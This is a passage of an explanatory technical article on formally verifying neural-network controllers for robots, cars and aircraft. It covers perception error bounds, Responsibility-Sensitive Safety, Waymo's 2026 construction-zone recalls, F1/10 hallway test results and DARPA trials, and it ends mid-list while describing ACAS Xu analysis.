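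*Abstract Rendering* (2025) starts from scenes reconstructed from camera images as many small, soft-edged blobs called Gaussian splats. The method bounds every image that a camera could produce from a range of positions. This could bring the geometry closer to a real place, but the reconstruction would still have to match that place when the robot arrives, including parked cars and anything else that has moved.

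### Bounding the perception error

A simpler approach leaves images out of the proof. It assumes that

estimated state = true state + error, with |error| ≤ *b*

and treats the error as one more disturbance. Engineers determine *b* by running the perception network on images for which they know the true state.

Lin and colleagues applied this to aircraft taxiing, with different steering gains. They proved that an aircraft starting on the centre line stays on the runway for 20 seconds when *b* is set to cover up to 99.68% of the errors in a set of simulated test images. At 99.7%, the same controller failed, but they found other gains that still worked.

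The proof excludes the 0.32% of images whose errors exceed the bound. If each image independently had a 0.32% chance of such an error, a run of 200 images would have a 47% chance of containing at least one. One large error need not cause an accident, but the proof does not apply to a run that contains it.

The bound can also change over time. In a second study, Lin and colleagues modelled a lunar rover that estimates its position from images. In the dark, its position error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction. Switching on the headlights resets the error but uses scarce energy. They calculated how long the rover could safely drive with its headlights off from each state, both with a neural controller and with a conventional one.

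Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns recorded errors into a bound with a stated confidence. In a simple version, engineers record the largest error on each of 99 test drives. The largest error on a new drive will then be no greater than the 95th smallest of these values with a probability of at least 95%. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) calculate separate bounds for different regions of the state space, because a camera image may blur at high speed but not at low speed. This gave much smaller reachable sets on mountain car and on a small racing car with lidar. The confidence level holds only if the new drive comes from the same conditions as the test drives, so test drives in summer do not support a bound for winter.

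A perception contract specifies how accurate perception must be for the safety proof to succeed. Engineers then check whether the network is that accurate. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies this approach to automated aircraft landing. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) learns error bounds from data and uses them on a real quadcopter landing on a marked pad.

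### Image sizes compared with a robotaxi

The images in these studies are tiny. The table compares them with the earlier estimate for Waymo's cameras.

| Source of images | Pixels | Relative to the braking benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Taxiing benchmark (8 × 16) | 128 | 0.125 |
| Braking benchmark (32 × 32) | 1,024 | 1 |
| Deterministic world models (96 × 96) | 9,216 | 9 |
| Geometric method (up to 100 × 100) | 10,000 | about 10 |
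| Taxiing images before shrinking (200 × 360) | 72,000 | about 70 |
| Waymo's cameras together | about 221 million | about 216,000 |

A vehicle in traffic cannot rely on shrunken images. A camera with a 60-degree horizontal field of view covers a width of about 35 metres at a distance of 30 metres. If the image is 32 pixels wide, each pixel covers more than a metre and a pedestrian is half a pixel wide. A 17-megapixel sensor like Waymo's, with the same field of view, would show the pedestrian about 70 pixels wide. The low-resolution image may be enough to judge the distance to a stationary car on an empty road, but it has too little detail to find a person between parked cars.

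A surrogate for a whole robotaxi would also have to generate images for every camera that are consistent with one another and with the lidar and radar data. For networks that process video, it would have to generate consistent sequences of images. Cai and colleagues say that handling higher resolution, more state variables and video will require further advances.

Error bounds are the easiest of these methods to apply to a high-resolution camera, because the verifier never processes an image. But they describe only small errors in the estimated position of a known object. If the network misses a pedestrian altogether, there is no estimated position to compare with the true one, so no value of *b* covers the mistake.

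## Other road users and unforeseen conditions

A bound on perception error requires a list of the objects a robot might meet, and in published proofs that list is very short. The table lists the surroundings in six of the problems described so far.

| Verification problem | What surrounds the machine | How the surroundings can change |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | One lead car in the same lane | The lead car brakes with a command of exactly −2 m/s² |
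| Emergency braking | One stationary vehicle | Not at all |
| Aircraft taxiing | One runway without other traffic | Small differences in the markings |
| Navigation benchmark | One square obstacle | Not at all |
| Small racing car with lidar | Straight walls | Not at all |
| Highway driving in KeYmaera X | One other car in a single lane | The other car accelerates or brakes at any time, within limits |

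Of the six models, only the highway model lets another road user make choices, and neither of the networks that Prebet and colleagues trained for it passed. None of the six includes a pedestrian, a traffic light or a road sign.

Adding road users makes a proof larger, because each one adds state variables. It also makes the proof harder to state, because someone must first specify how those road users may behave and how the robot must treat them, and faster computers do not make that easier.

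### The cost of two more state variables

The emergency braking benchmark's 10,000 cells (100 distance intervals times 100 speed intervals) took 1,043 GPU-hours, or about six GPU-minutes each.

Suppose a pedestrian now crosses the road along a fixed line. This adds two state variables, the pedestrian's distance from the kerb and walking speed. At the same resolution,

number of cells = 100 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 100 million

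computing time = 1,043 × 10,000 ≈ 10.4 million GPU-hours

A single GPU would need nearly 1,200 years, and a cluster of 1,000 about 14 months. A second pedestrian would multiply the computing time by 10,000 again. The estimate assumes that each cell takes as long as before, which is probably too optimistic because the image generator would also have to draw the pedestrian.

An adaptive method would need far fewer cells, because it starts with large ones and splits only those it cannot decide. If the car is moving slowly 50 metres away, for example, the pedestrian's exact walking speed makes no difference, so one cell can cover the whole range of walking speeds.

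Small cells matter most along the boundary between safe and unsafe states. With four state variables, this boundary is a three-dimensional surface that crosses roughly 100³, or one million, of the 100 million cells. Checking these cells would take about 270,000 GPU-hours at 16 minutes each, the average for the benchmark's hard cells. That is a fortieth of the time needed for the full grid, but the real reduction would probably be smaller. With two state variables, the boundary should cross only a few hundred cells, yet the older method left 3,868 undecided. Each further pair of variables also multiplies the number of boundary cells by 10,000, as it does for the full grid. Splitting cells adaptively might therefore make verification feasible with one pedestrian, but not at a busy junction.

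Another option is to write a separate proof for each of the other road users. A robotaxi among 20 road users would then need 20 proofs with eight state variables each, instead of one with 84. But the separate proofs can require incompatible actions. For example, braking hard protects a pedestrian in front but endangers the car if a truck is close behind. The proofs combine into one that covers all the road users only if a rule specifies in advance which of two road users has to react to the other.

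### Worst-case motion

The most cautious way to model other road users is to assume they might do anything physically possible. A pedestrian who can run at up to 3 m/s could be anywhere within 3 metres of the starting point after one second, and within 9 metres after three. A robot that stays out of this growing circle avoids the pedestrian whatever the pedestrian does, as long as the pedestrian never exceeds 3 m/s.

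A pedestrian can walk into a parked robot, so the specification has to be weaker than "no contact ever". A common choice, passive safety, requires only that the robot has stopped before any contact.

The pavement robot from the earlier example takes up to 1.3 metres and 1.25 seconds to stop. A runner covers 3.75 metres in that time, so the robot would have to start braking whenever a person ahead came within about 5 metres, and it would hardly move on a crowded pavement.

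A useful safety proof for a two-way road has to assume that oncoming drivers stay in their lane. If the verifier instead assumed worst-case motion, it would have to report a possible crash every time two cars passed each other. Suppose two cars approach each other in neighbouring lanes, 2 metres apart, each travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). A driver who swerves with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² crosses those 2 metres in one second, while the cars come 30 metres closer, and neither car can stop that quickly.

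### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In 2017 Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which expresses the duties of a careful driver as formulas. A car must keep a safe distance from the one in front, must not cut in recklessly, and must slow down where it cannot see. It must also give way to a driver who wrongly takes the right of way, and avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another. The formulas assume limits on how other road users can reasonably behave. The car must handle any behaviour within those limits, but is not considered at fault for crashes caused by behaviour outside them.

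The best-known formula gives the minimum gap between two cars in the same lane:

minimum gap = *v*ᵣ × ρ + ½ × *a* × ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a* × ρ)² / (2*b*) − *v*_f² / (2*B*)

Here *v*ᵣ is the speed of the rear car and *v*_f is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes time ρ to react and may accelerate at up to *a* during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at no more than *B*. The first three terms add up to the longest distance the rear car could travel before it stops. The last term is the shortest distance in which the front car could stop. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

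With the values from the KeYmaera X example (both cars at 30 m/s, ρ = 1 s, *a* = *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s²),

minimum gap = 30 + 2 + 144.5 − 56.25 = 120.25 m

Adding 5 metres for the length of a car gives 125.25 metres, exactly the distance the highway model required before the controlled car could accelerate. The two distances agree because both come from comparing the same stopping points under the same assumptions. RSS is a rule and does not show that any particular network obeys it, but the check by Prebet and colleagues could.

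RSS also makes the rear vehicle responsible for keeping the gap, so the car can brake for the pedestrian in front, within the limit *B*, without considering the truck behind. If the car must brake for several road users, it follows the strictest braking requirement. Checking the car against each road user separately is then enough, as long as everyone follows the rules.

The required gap depends heavily on the values that somebody chooses for other people's behaviour and the car's own abilities:

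| Assumptions at 30 m/s | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| Front car brakes at up to 8 m/s²; rear car reacts in 0.5 s, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² meanwhile and then brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 39 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 8 m/s²; rear car reacts in 1 s, accelerates at up to 4 m/s² meanwhile and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more | 120 m |
| As in the row above, but the front car can stop dead, for instance by hitting something | 176.5 m |

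A proof can't establish which row is right. At 30 m/s, a 120-metre gap is four seconds long, and in dense traffic other drivers would keep moving into it.

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops after 45 metres instead of 56.25. A rear car that kept exactly to the 120.25-metre gap is then 11.25 metres short in the worst case, and hits the front car at about 9.5 m/s, or 34 km/h. Under RSS the rear car did nothing wrong, but that does not protect the passengers. There are no crashes if all drivers keep to the rules and the assumed limits hold. If only one car keeps to the rules, RSS guarantees only that this car will not be to blame for a crash, which is much weaker than what most people would expect "safe" to mean.

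A broken assumption does not have to end in a crash, though. Suppose a driver cuts in 40 metres ahead at the same speed and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². The gap is far shorter than the formula requires, and a rear car that braked at only 4 m/s² would crash. If the rear car instead holds its speed for the one-second reaction time and then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops 10 metres behind the other car. The proof does not cover this case because it relies only on the guaranteed minimum braking of 4 m/s².

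*Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2021) describes the general form of such an arrangement as a contract, which lists what a component may assume about its environment and what it must deliver when those assumptions hold. The paper notes that the theory of contracts is well established, but that applying it to autonomous systems still requires better tools and languages.

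### Who lists the situations?

RSS assumes the car already knows where the lanes are and who is in them. On a real road, someone also has to specify which situations can occur and what counts as safe in each.

Fremont and colleagues write situations as short programs in a language called Scenic. One program describes a pedestrian who steps into the road after a variable delay, walks a few metres, hesitates, then continues. They simulated more than 1,000 versions of it with an existing automated driving system and found several dozen safety violations. They then repeated selected cases on a test track with a robotic dummy, where the car had several unsafe runs and one collision.

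The kind of program used in these tests could also define the environment for a proof, but it would still cover only the conditions its programmer thought of. In another study, the group searched for failures in TaxiNet, an aircraft taxiing network, and found that it performed poorly at certain times of day. Retraining the network on images with better coverage of the day removed the problem. The search could find this problem because time of day was one of the quantities the group had thought to vary.

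### Waymo's construction zones

For example, Waymo's fleet of thousands of cars had trouble with freeway construction in 2026. Waymo filed a recall notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The notice explains that the cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. According to Waymo, this could happen because the software failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

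The first six events happened in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and recalled 3,871 driving systems. By 29 June, all cars capable of driverless operation had new software meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them higher among hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Freeway operations first resumed on 25 June, according to the filing. Sataua reported that freeway rides for passengers returned gradually from late July.

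The fix did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police hold back the traffic behind them. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the incidents came after the corrective actions for May. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. By its own figures, its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

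On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall concerning closed freeway lanes. It covers 4,488 vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reported on 30 November in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The filing lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. As of 30 November, Waymo was keeping the cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent remedy.

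The incidents came in clusters. Five of the six Phoenix incidents happened on a single day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Cars with the same software that encounter the same closure tend to make the same mistake, so one gap in the list of situations can affect every car that passes.

### Which proofs could have caught this?

None of the proofs in the first table could have ruled out the incidents in October and November. A car that enters a closed lane but keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead still satisfies the cruise control specification, the highway model and the RSS distance formula. The incidents involved no collisions, so all of them would satisfy a specification that forbids only collisions.

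Treating the cones as obstacles would not have been enough either. If cones stand 20 metres apart, for example, a car 2 metres wide can easily steer between them without touching any. The specification would have needed a separate rule:

*If a lane is closed from point p onward, the car is never in that lane beyond p.*

The rule about closed lanes fits on one line, but it needs a definition of "closed", and people close lanes with signs, cones, flashing arrows or a parked police car. A list from the road authority could have identified the planned closures in Phoenix, if it was complete and up to date. The car has to detect any other closures from its sensor data.

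Waymo's two causes would need quite different proofs. Existing methods come closest to ruling out wrong priorities, which are decision errors. A verifier could take the closed lane, the other hazard and their distances as inputs, and search for cases where the network chooses the closed lane, much as Prebet and colleagues searched for cases where a network failed to brake. Waymo's networks are far too large for this today, but a developer could try it on a small decision network.

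The specification for that search would have to rank the dangers. Driving into an empty closed lane is sensible if the only alternative is to hit a stopped truck, and wrong if the car could have braked. Fremont and colleagues point to rulebooks, which arrange such requirements in a hierarchy. An invented rulebook for this case might read:

1. Do not hit a person.
2. Do not hit a vehicle or a large object.
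3. Do not enter a closed lane.
4. Do not brake harder than is comfortable.

With this order, a car may enter the closed lane only if staying out would break rule 1 or 2. If rules 3 and 4 were swapped, a car that drove between the cones to avoid firm braking would meet the specification. A controller could then pass verification and still show the behaviour that later led to Waymo's recall. The recall report does not name the other hazards, so we cannot tell which ranking would have ruled out the events in May.

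Failure to recognise a work zone is a perception problem. Proving that a system recognises work zones would require an image generator that covers every arrangement of cones, signs and work vehicles, in daylight and in the dark. The largest such proof so far covers one stationary car in images 32 pixels wide. An error bound doesn't help because it excludes missed objects.

One part of Waymo's June remedy, slowing the car when it detects that it *may* be in a construction zone, is easier to state precisely. It could be specified as "if the estimated probability of a construction zone is above 10%, the commanded speed is below 10 m/s" (the numbers are invented). Network verifiers are built to check statements like this, which concern only a network's inputs and outputs. The rule would limit the damage when detection is uncertain, but it would not keep the car out of the zone, and it would have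 no effect if the estimated probability were low in an actual construction zone.

Handling the traffic break on Interstate 280 would require another rule. There were no cones, so a specification about closed lanes would not apply. The rule would have to forbid the car from overtaking police vehicles that are holding back traffic, and the car would need a way to distinguish them from a patrol car that is just driving slowly.

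### Rules that are clear and rules that are not

Waymo's other recalls vary in how hard their rules are to write. The second recall of 19 November concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A specification for this case has to include memory, since an order to stop presumably remains valid while a truck blocks the car's view of the officer. The model then needs a state variable for the last signal and a rule for how long that signal stays valid.

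NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a May 2026 recall over flooding. On faster roads, a car could slow down for a flooded lane that might be impassable, but not stop. A rule to stop for every puddle would be easy to specify but useless in the rain, so the rule has to depend on the water's depth, which a camera can't measure directly.

By contrast, the rule to stay stopped while a school bus has its stop arm out is simple to state and was well known before Waymo's cars drove anywhere. Even so, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* lists an event in September 2025 in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the arm had retracted. Waymo updated its software, but Claims Journal reports that most of the violations NHTSA is now investigating happened after the update. Waymo lacked a controller that reliably followed the rule. A proof that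 the controller did so would have been valuable, but it would have had to cover the recognition of the bus and its arm, and the remote staff who sometimes advise the car.

By June 2026 Waymo had recalled its robotaxis six times. Parks recounts in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* that the earlier recalls covered gates, chains, utility poles and towed vehicles. Each recall added a situation to the list of known hazards after cars had met it on the road, so a proof written in 2025 would have covered only the hazards known by then.

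When a situation is too hard, an operator can remove it from the operational design domain. When Waymo takes its cars off freeways, it does what an engineer does by choosing a smaller initial set when a verifier cannot finish a proof. This solves the problem immediately, but passengers lose trips they wanted. To restore those trips, Waymo has to satisfy the DMV that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and, in Potter's summary, "other roadway hazards". An engineer could start writing a specification for construction zones and emergency vehicles, but "other roadway hazards" is too vague to specify until someone lists them.

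## Verified controllers on physical machines

The most direct way to test whether a proof holds on a real machine is to verify a network, run it on the machine and count how often it fails. Few research groups have done this, and the most thorough published attempt used a one-tenth-scale car.

### The F1/10 racing car

The F1/10 is a small car built for an autonomous racing competition. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) drove it through a hallway with right-angled turns. The car can reach 40 mph, but they fixed the throttle to limit it to about 2.4 m/s (5.4 mph), and a neural network controlled only the steering.

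The network's only input came from a lidar that measured distances of up to 5 metres along 1,081 rays spread over 270 degrees. Ten times a second, the network converted the distances from some of these rays into a steering angle. No other component supplied the car's position, so the network had to do its own perception.

A bare hallway is much easier to model than a camera image, because geometry determines every reading:

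reading = distance to the wall / cos(angle)

The distance is measured along the shortest line from the car to the wall, and the angle is between that line and the ray. Suppose the wall is 0.75 metres away. A ray pointing straight at it reads 0.75 metres, and turning the car by one degree changes this by only a tenth of a millimetre. A ray at 80 degrees reads 4.32 metres, and the same turn can change it to 4.79 metres. One degree of uncertainty about the car's heading therefore becomes almost half a metre of uncertainty in one of the network's inputs. Near a corner, a ray may hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to follow each possibility separately. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

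The plant model has four state variables, two for position and one each for speed and heading. Ivanov and colleagues used it to train twelve networks that each take 21 rays as input. They trained half with DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also trains a second network to evaluate the controller's actions. They trained the other half with TD3, which uses two such evaluating networks to make training more stable. Each controller had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons. The larger ones had 19,457 parameters, about twice as many as the network in the quadrotor benchmark.

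The car starts anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide in the middle of the hallway. It must stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for the next seven seconds, or 70 control steps, which is long enough to take one turn and reach the middle of the next hallway.

The networks' neurons use the smooth function tanh, which is the solution of a simple differential equation. The verifier, Verisig, can therefore rewrite the whole network as differential equations and pass them, along with the car's equations, to a tool designed for physical systems. To keep the approximations tight, Ivanov and colleagues divided the starting strip into slices 1 to 5 millimetres wide and verified each one separately.

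Verisig proved the specification for ten of the twelve networks. An average slice took between 69 minutes and 6.4 hours, depending on the network, so a complete proof needed roughly 53 to 466 hours of processor time. For the other two networks, Verisig had not reached a result after 10 hours on the thinnest slices.

Ivanov and colleagues used four more networks to test the effect of adding rays. With 41 rays and 64 neurons per layer, Verisig verified 98 of 100 slices, and the researchers stopped the last two runs after 24 hours. Verisig could not verify a network with 41 rays and 128 neurons per layer, or either of the networks with 61 rays. The practical limit was therefore about 40 rays, or 4% of a full scan. As in CLIPPER's benchmarks, the main difficulty was outside the network. The models of the car and the lidar took 80% to 95% of the computing time.

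### 240 test drives

Ivanov and colleagues then ran all twelve 21-ray networks on the real car, including the two without a proof. The hallway had the same dimensions as the one in the model but also had reflective surfaces. Each network made ten seven-second runs with most of these surfaces covered and ten in the unmodified hallway. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

| Networks | Safe runs, reflective surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
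|---|---|---|
| Four DDPG networks with a proof | 35 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Two DDPG networks without a proof | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Six TD3 networks, all with a proof | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| All twelve | 109 of 120 | 72 of 120 |

With the ten verified networks, the car crashed in 10 of 100 runs in the covered hallway and 36 of 100 in the unmodified one. The proofs hold for a lidar that always measures the distance to the wall. On the real car, a laser beam that struck a reflective surface could bounce away without returning, and the lidar then registered no obstacle in that direction. Covering the surfaces reduced these faults, but the remaining ones caused the crashes in the covered hallway.

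Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the surroundings resembled the model, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. In the covered hallway, the two unverified networks did as well as the verified ones, so the results show that the model was fairly accurate but not that verification made a difference. In the unmodified hallway, the training algorithm predicted safety much better than verification did. TD3 networks were safe in 83% of runs, compared with 35% for verified DDPG networks and 40% for unverified ones. The comparison between verified and unverified networks is rough because only two were unverified.

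The faults were fairly easy to reproduce in simulation. Ivanov and colleagues removed five randomly chosen rays near the turn and tested four of the networks again. The two DDPG networks were safe in 24% and 51% of simulated runs, and the two TD3 networks in 75% and 83%. In the real hallway, the same four networks were safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten runs. Simulating the fault put the networks in roughly the same order as the hallway runs, which the proofs had not done. Neither training algorithm produced a network that coped with the faults. A missing ray changes the input by metres, far more than the small random errors that developers usually add during training. Ivanov and colleagues suggest networks with a memory, which could use earlier scans to predict where the wall should be.

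### Testing a model against recorded motion

The hallway results raise the question of how engineers could have discovered the mismatch before the car crashed. Conformance checking, introduced earlier, compares the model with recordings of the machine. For each pair of consecutive measurements, engineers calculate

mismatch = (next state − state) / δ − *F*(state) − *B* × command

where δ is the time between measurements and *F* and *B* come from the plant model. The mismatch is the disturbance that would make the model reproduce the recording exactly. If the disturbance set *E* contains every mismatch, and the proof still succeeds with that *E*, the guarantee covers all the recorded motion. It also covers future runs from the initial set whose mismatches stay inside *E*.

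The F1/10's speed equation is simple enough to try this on. At the fixed throttle it becomes

rate of change of speed = 3.92 − 1.633 × speed

so the speed settles at 2.4 m/s. Suppose a recording shows the car at 2.00 m/s and, 0.1 seconds later, at 2.09 m/s (these measurements are invented). The model predicts an acceleration of 3.92 − 1.633 × 2 = 0.65 m/s², but the recorded acceleration is 0.9 m/s². The mismatch is 0.25 m/s².

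If no recording shows a larger mismatch in either direction, engineers can let *E* range from −0.25 to 0.25 m/s² and repeat the proof. The new proof is harder because a constant disturbance of 0.25 m/s² changes the car's top speed by 0.15 m/s and the distance it covers in seven seconds by about a metre. The verifier then has to allow for positions spread over about two metres of hallway, where before it could predict the car's progress almost exactly. A more accurate model would reduce this spread and leave the proof with less to cover.

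Engineers can check a sensor model the same way, by comparing recorded readings with predicted ones. Ivanov and colleagues did this with the car standing still and found that more than 90% of the rays that were not reflected came within 5 centimetres of the prediction. But if a ray is reflected and the lidar reports its maximum of 5 metres for a wall 1 metre away, the error is 4 metres. The proof would fail if it had to allow for errors that large, and it should fail, because the networks do crash the car when rays go missing. A few scans recorded in the unmodified hallway would have shown that the original proofs did not apply there.

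Future mismatches may be larger than any in the recordings. Conformal prediction can limit the probability of this, but only if conditions stay the same as when the recordings were made. A different floor, a worn tyre or a low battery changes those conditions.

*ModelGuard* (2021) automates a related check by searching a range of parameter values for one at which the model reproduces a recording within a chosen error. The paper applies this check to an F1/10 car and to a detailed simulator of an underwater vehicle. *ModelGuard* accepted 21 of 36 simulator runs as consistent with the model. Only 18 of the 36 came from the undamaged vehicle, so at least three of the accepted runs had a damaged fin. A tolerance loose enough to accept normal variation can also accept some faulty runs.

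*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) uses such checks while the machine is running. Its example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The safety proof assumes that the vehicle is in a position and heading for which verification succeeded, and that it turns as the model predicts. A separate monitor estimates the confidence in each assumption, and the method combines the two estimates into a confidence that the vehicle will stay safe. In the tests, a fin had a 33% chance of getting stuck, which would break the second assumption. These tests again used a simulator instead of a physical vehicle, though it was more detailed than the model in the proof.

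*Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) estimates the risk that a controller that performs well in simulation will crash the real F1/10 car. This suits the hallway results better than a yes-or-no proof does, since the verified networks crashed in anywhere from none to all of their ten runs. The estimate applies only as far as the assumed difference between simulation and reality is correct.

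### Small drones and a toy robot

Flights of small quadrotors provide some evidence, but the proofs behind them are weaker. *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) describes a flight in which a neural network had to keep a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, close to a planned path despite disturbances. The researchers used a model with seven state variables to compute how far the drone could stray. In a motion capture arena, where external cameras tracked its position, the drone stayed well within the computed bound.

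The flight does not count as a test of a proved controller, though. The researchers say that the method could provide a rigorous guarantee if the worst possible disturbance at every moment were known, but that they had no such guarantee for this flight. They had only a learned approximation of that disturbance, which could be weaker than the true worst case. The quadcopter mentioned earlier, which landed on a marked pad with learned perception bounds, is a similar case because its bounds also came from data.

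More recent work with formal methods has often been tested only in simulation. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) analyses a network that steers a six-state quadrotor model around two spherical obstacles. The network has two layers of 32 neurons and imitates a conventional controller. All the paper's experiments are numerical. The quadrotor flights in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* were also simulated.

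In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) studied a controller that has to keep a glider, modelled on the winged seeds of the Alsomitra vine, close to a target path. Training for robustness improved the networks, but Kessler and colleagues found the benefit limited in scope and usefulness. They attribute this to restrictions in the two verification tools they used, one of which was CORA, and to the complexity of the glider's motion, which kept the reachability analysis small.

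In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) tried to build a verified network for a real robot but stopped at a much earlier stage. They used a JetBot, a cheap educational robot with a camera, on a track made of Lego road plates. They took 385 photographs and trained a network to locate the centre of the track in them. To make verification easier, they shrank the images to 112 by 112 greyscale pixels and kept the network to about 234,000 parameters.

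They tried to prove that a tiny change to an image would move the predicted centre of the track only slightly, and did not attempt a closed-loop proof. One leading verifier did not support networks that output coordinates instead of class labels, at least without modification. Of four others, two could not process the network's structure, one stopped with an unexplained error and one returned "unknown". NNV did produce bounds. When each pixel could change by 0.001 on a normalised scale, the bounds on the centre's horizontal position ran from pixel 9 to pixel 107. At 0.01, they covered the whole image.

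Bukhari and colleagues also built the robustness requirement into the training of a second version of the network. This version satisfied the requirement much more often in tests, but NNV's bounds for it were no tighter. They report no test drive with either version. The network is larger than most in closed-loop benchmarks but tiny compared with those in a commercial vehicle. The team's experience suggests that incompatible software can stop a project before computing time becomes a problem.

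### DARPA's aircraft, ground and underwater trials

The US military's research agency, DARPA, helped fund the F1/10 study and paid for trials on larger machines through its Assured Autonomy programme. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the results of the first 18 months.

A small Boeing test aircraft taxied on an airfield using learned components. Assurance software detected an obstacle and triggered a route around it, and it stopped the aircraft when something obscured the camera. These results concern this backup software. The closed-loop proofs for camera-based taxiing used an image generator in place of the camera.

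HRL Laboratories worked with an MRZR, a light off-road military vehicle. A learned component sorted lidar points into "ground" and "not ground" so the vehicle could find obstacles. The team verified mathematical properties of this component and added a monitor that measured how far the vehicle deviated from its model. DARPA reports that the component performed significantly better than a baseline. However, avoiding an obstacle also requires the vehicle to plan a path and follow it.

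The underwater trial involved a vehicle inspecting equipment on the seafloor without a map. DARPA emphasises savings in time and energy from the learned components. The published proofs for this kind of vehicle cover much simpler situations:

- *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023) uses a model with four state variables and a network with two layers of 32 neurons. The vehicle has to stay within a safe range of a pipeline for 30 seconds. A verifier identifies starting positions from which it fails, and an algorithm adjusts the network without spoiling the positions from which it already succeeds.
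- An underwater study also titled *Case Study* (2020) verifies that a vehicle avoids one stationary object in four scenarios.

Sandeep Neema, who managed the programme, said that important work remained before the technologies would be ready for deployment.

The programme's most ambitious flight was in 2021, when Boeing tested a collision avoidance network on a Cessna 208, a full-size single-engine aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes the test. The network has two layers of 256 neurons and receives eight numbers about the two aircraft and the destination. It learned from the equivalent of about three years of flying in a simple two-dimensional simulator.

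Boeing dealt with differences between the model and the real aircraft partly by making the model less agile. The simulated aircraft could turn at no more than 3 degrees per second, while the Cessna can manage 5, so the Cessna could fly any turn the network planned. Connecting the network directly to the aircraft's controller had proved unreliable and caused oscillations, so the system instead ran the network inside the simple simulator and converted the result into 20 waypoints. The existing autopilot followed these waypoints and corrected small deviations.

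In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. Most failures began with the aircraft already too close together. Osipychev and colleagues conclude that the network needs a separate safety layer. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a demonstration in which a monitor could switch to a backup planner, including one test that deliberately used a defective network.

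Cofer also reports a formal analysis of a Boeing collision avoidance network. It showed that the aircraft always turns away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Both results concern the network's response to a given situation and do not prove that a complete encounter is safe. The analysis did find a specific fault that engineers could investigate, which the 98% success rate alone would not have revealed.

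### ACAS Xu: a famous benchmark that does not fly

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system that tells an unmanned aircraft when and in which direction to turn. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations in advance and stored the results in a table. To save memory, researchers proposed replacing an early version of the table with 45 small neural networks, which took up about a thousandth of the space.

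Genin, Papusha and colleagues note in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* that these networks became a standard test for verification tools. A typical property requires the network to command a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Verifiers can prove such properties by analysing a single decision of one network. This does not show that the two aircraft will not collide, because the advice can change every second.

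*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) proved that networks inspired by the ACAS X family keep aircraft safe throughout an encounter. The proofs assumed limits on how the aircraft move, and relaxing these limits led to potentially unsafe encounters.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, then analysed the closed loop for the well-known 45 networks. They gave the system every advantage: perfect sensors, immediate turns and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. Their method has three steps:

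1. It rounds positions, speeds and headings to fixed values before they reach the network. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, and the verifier can simply run it on each one, whatever its size.
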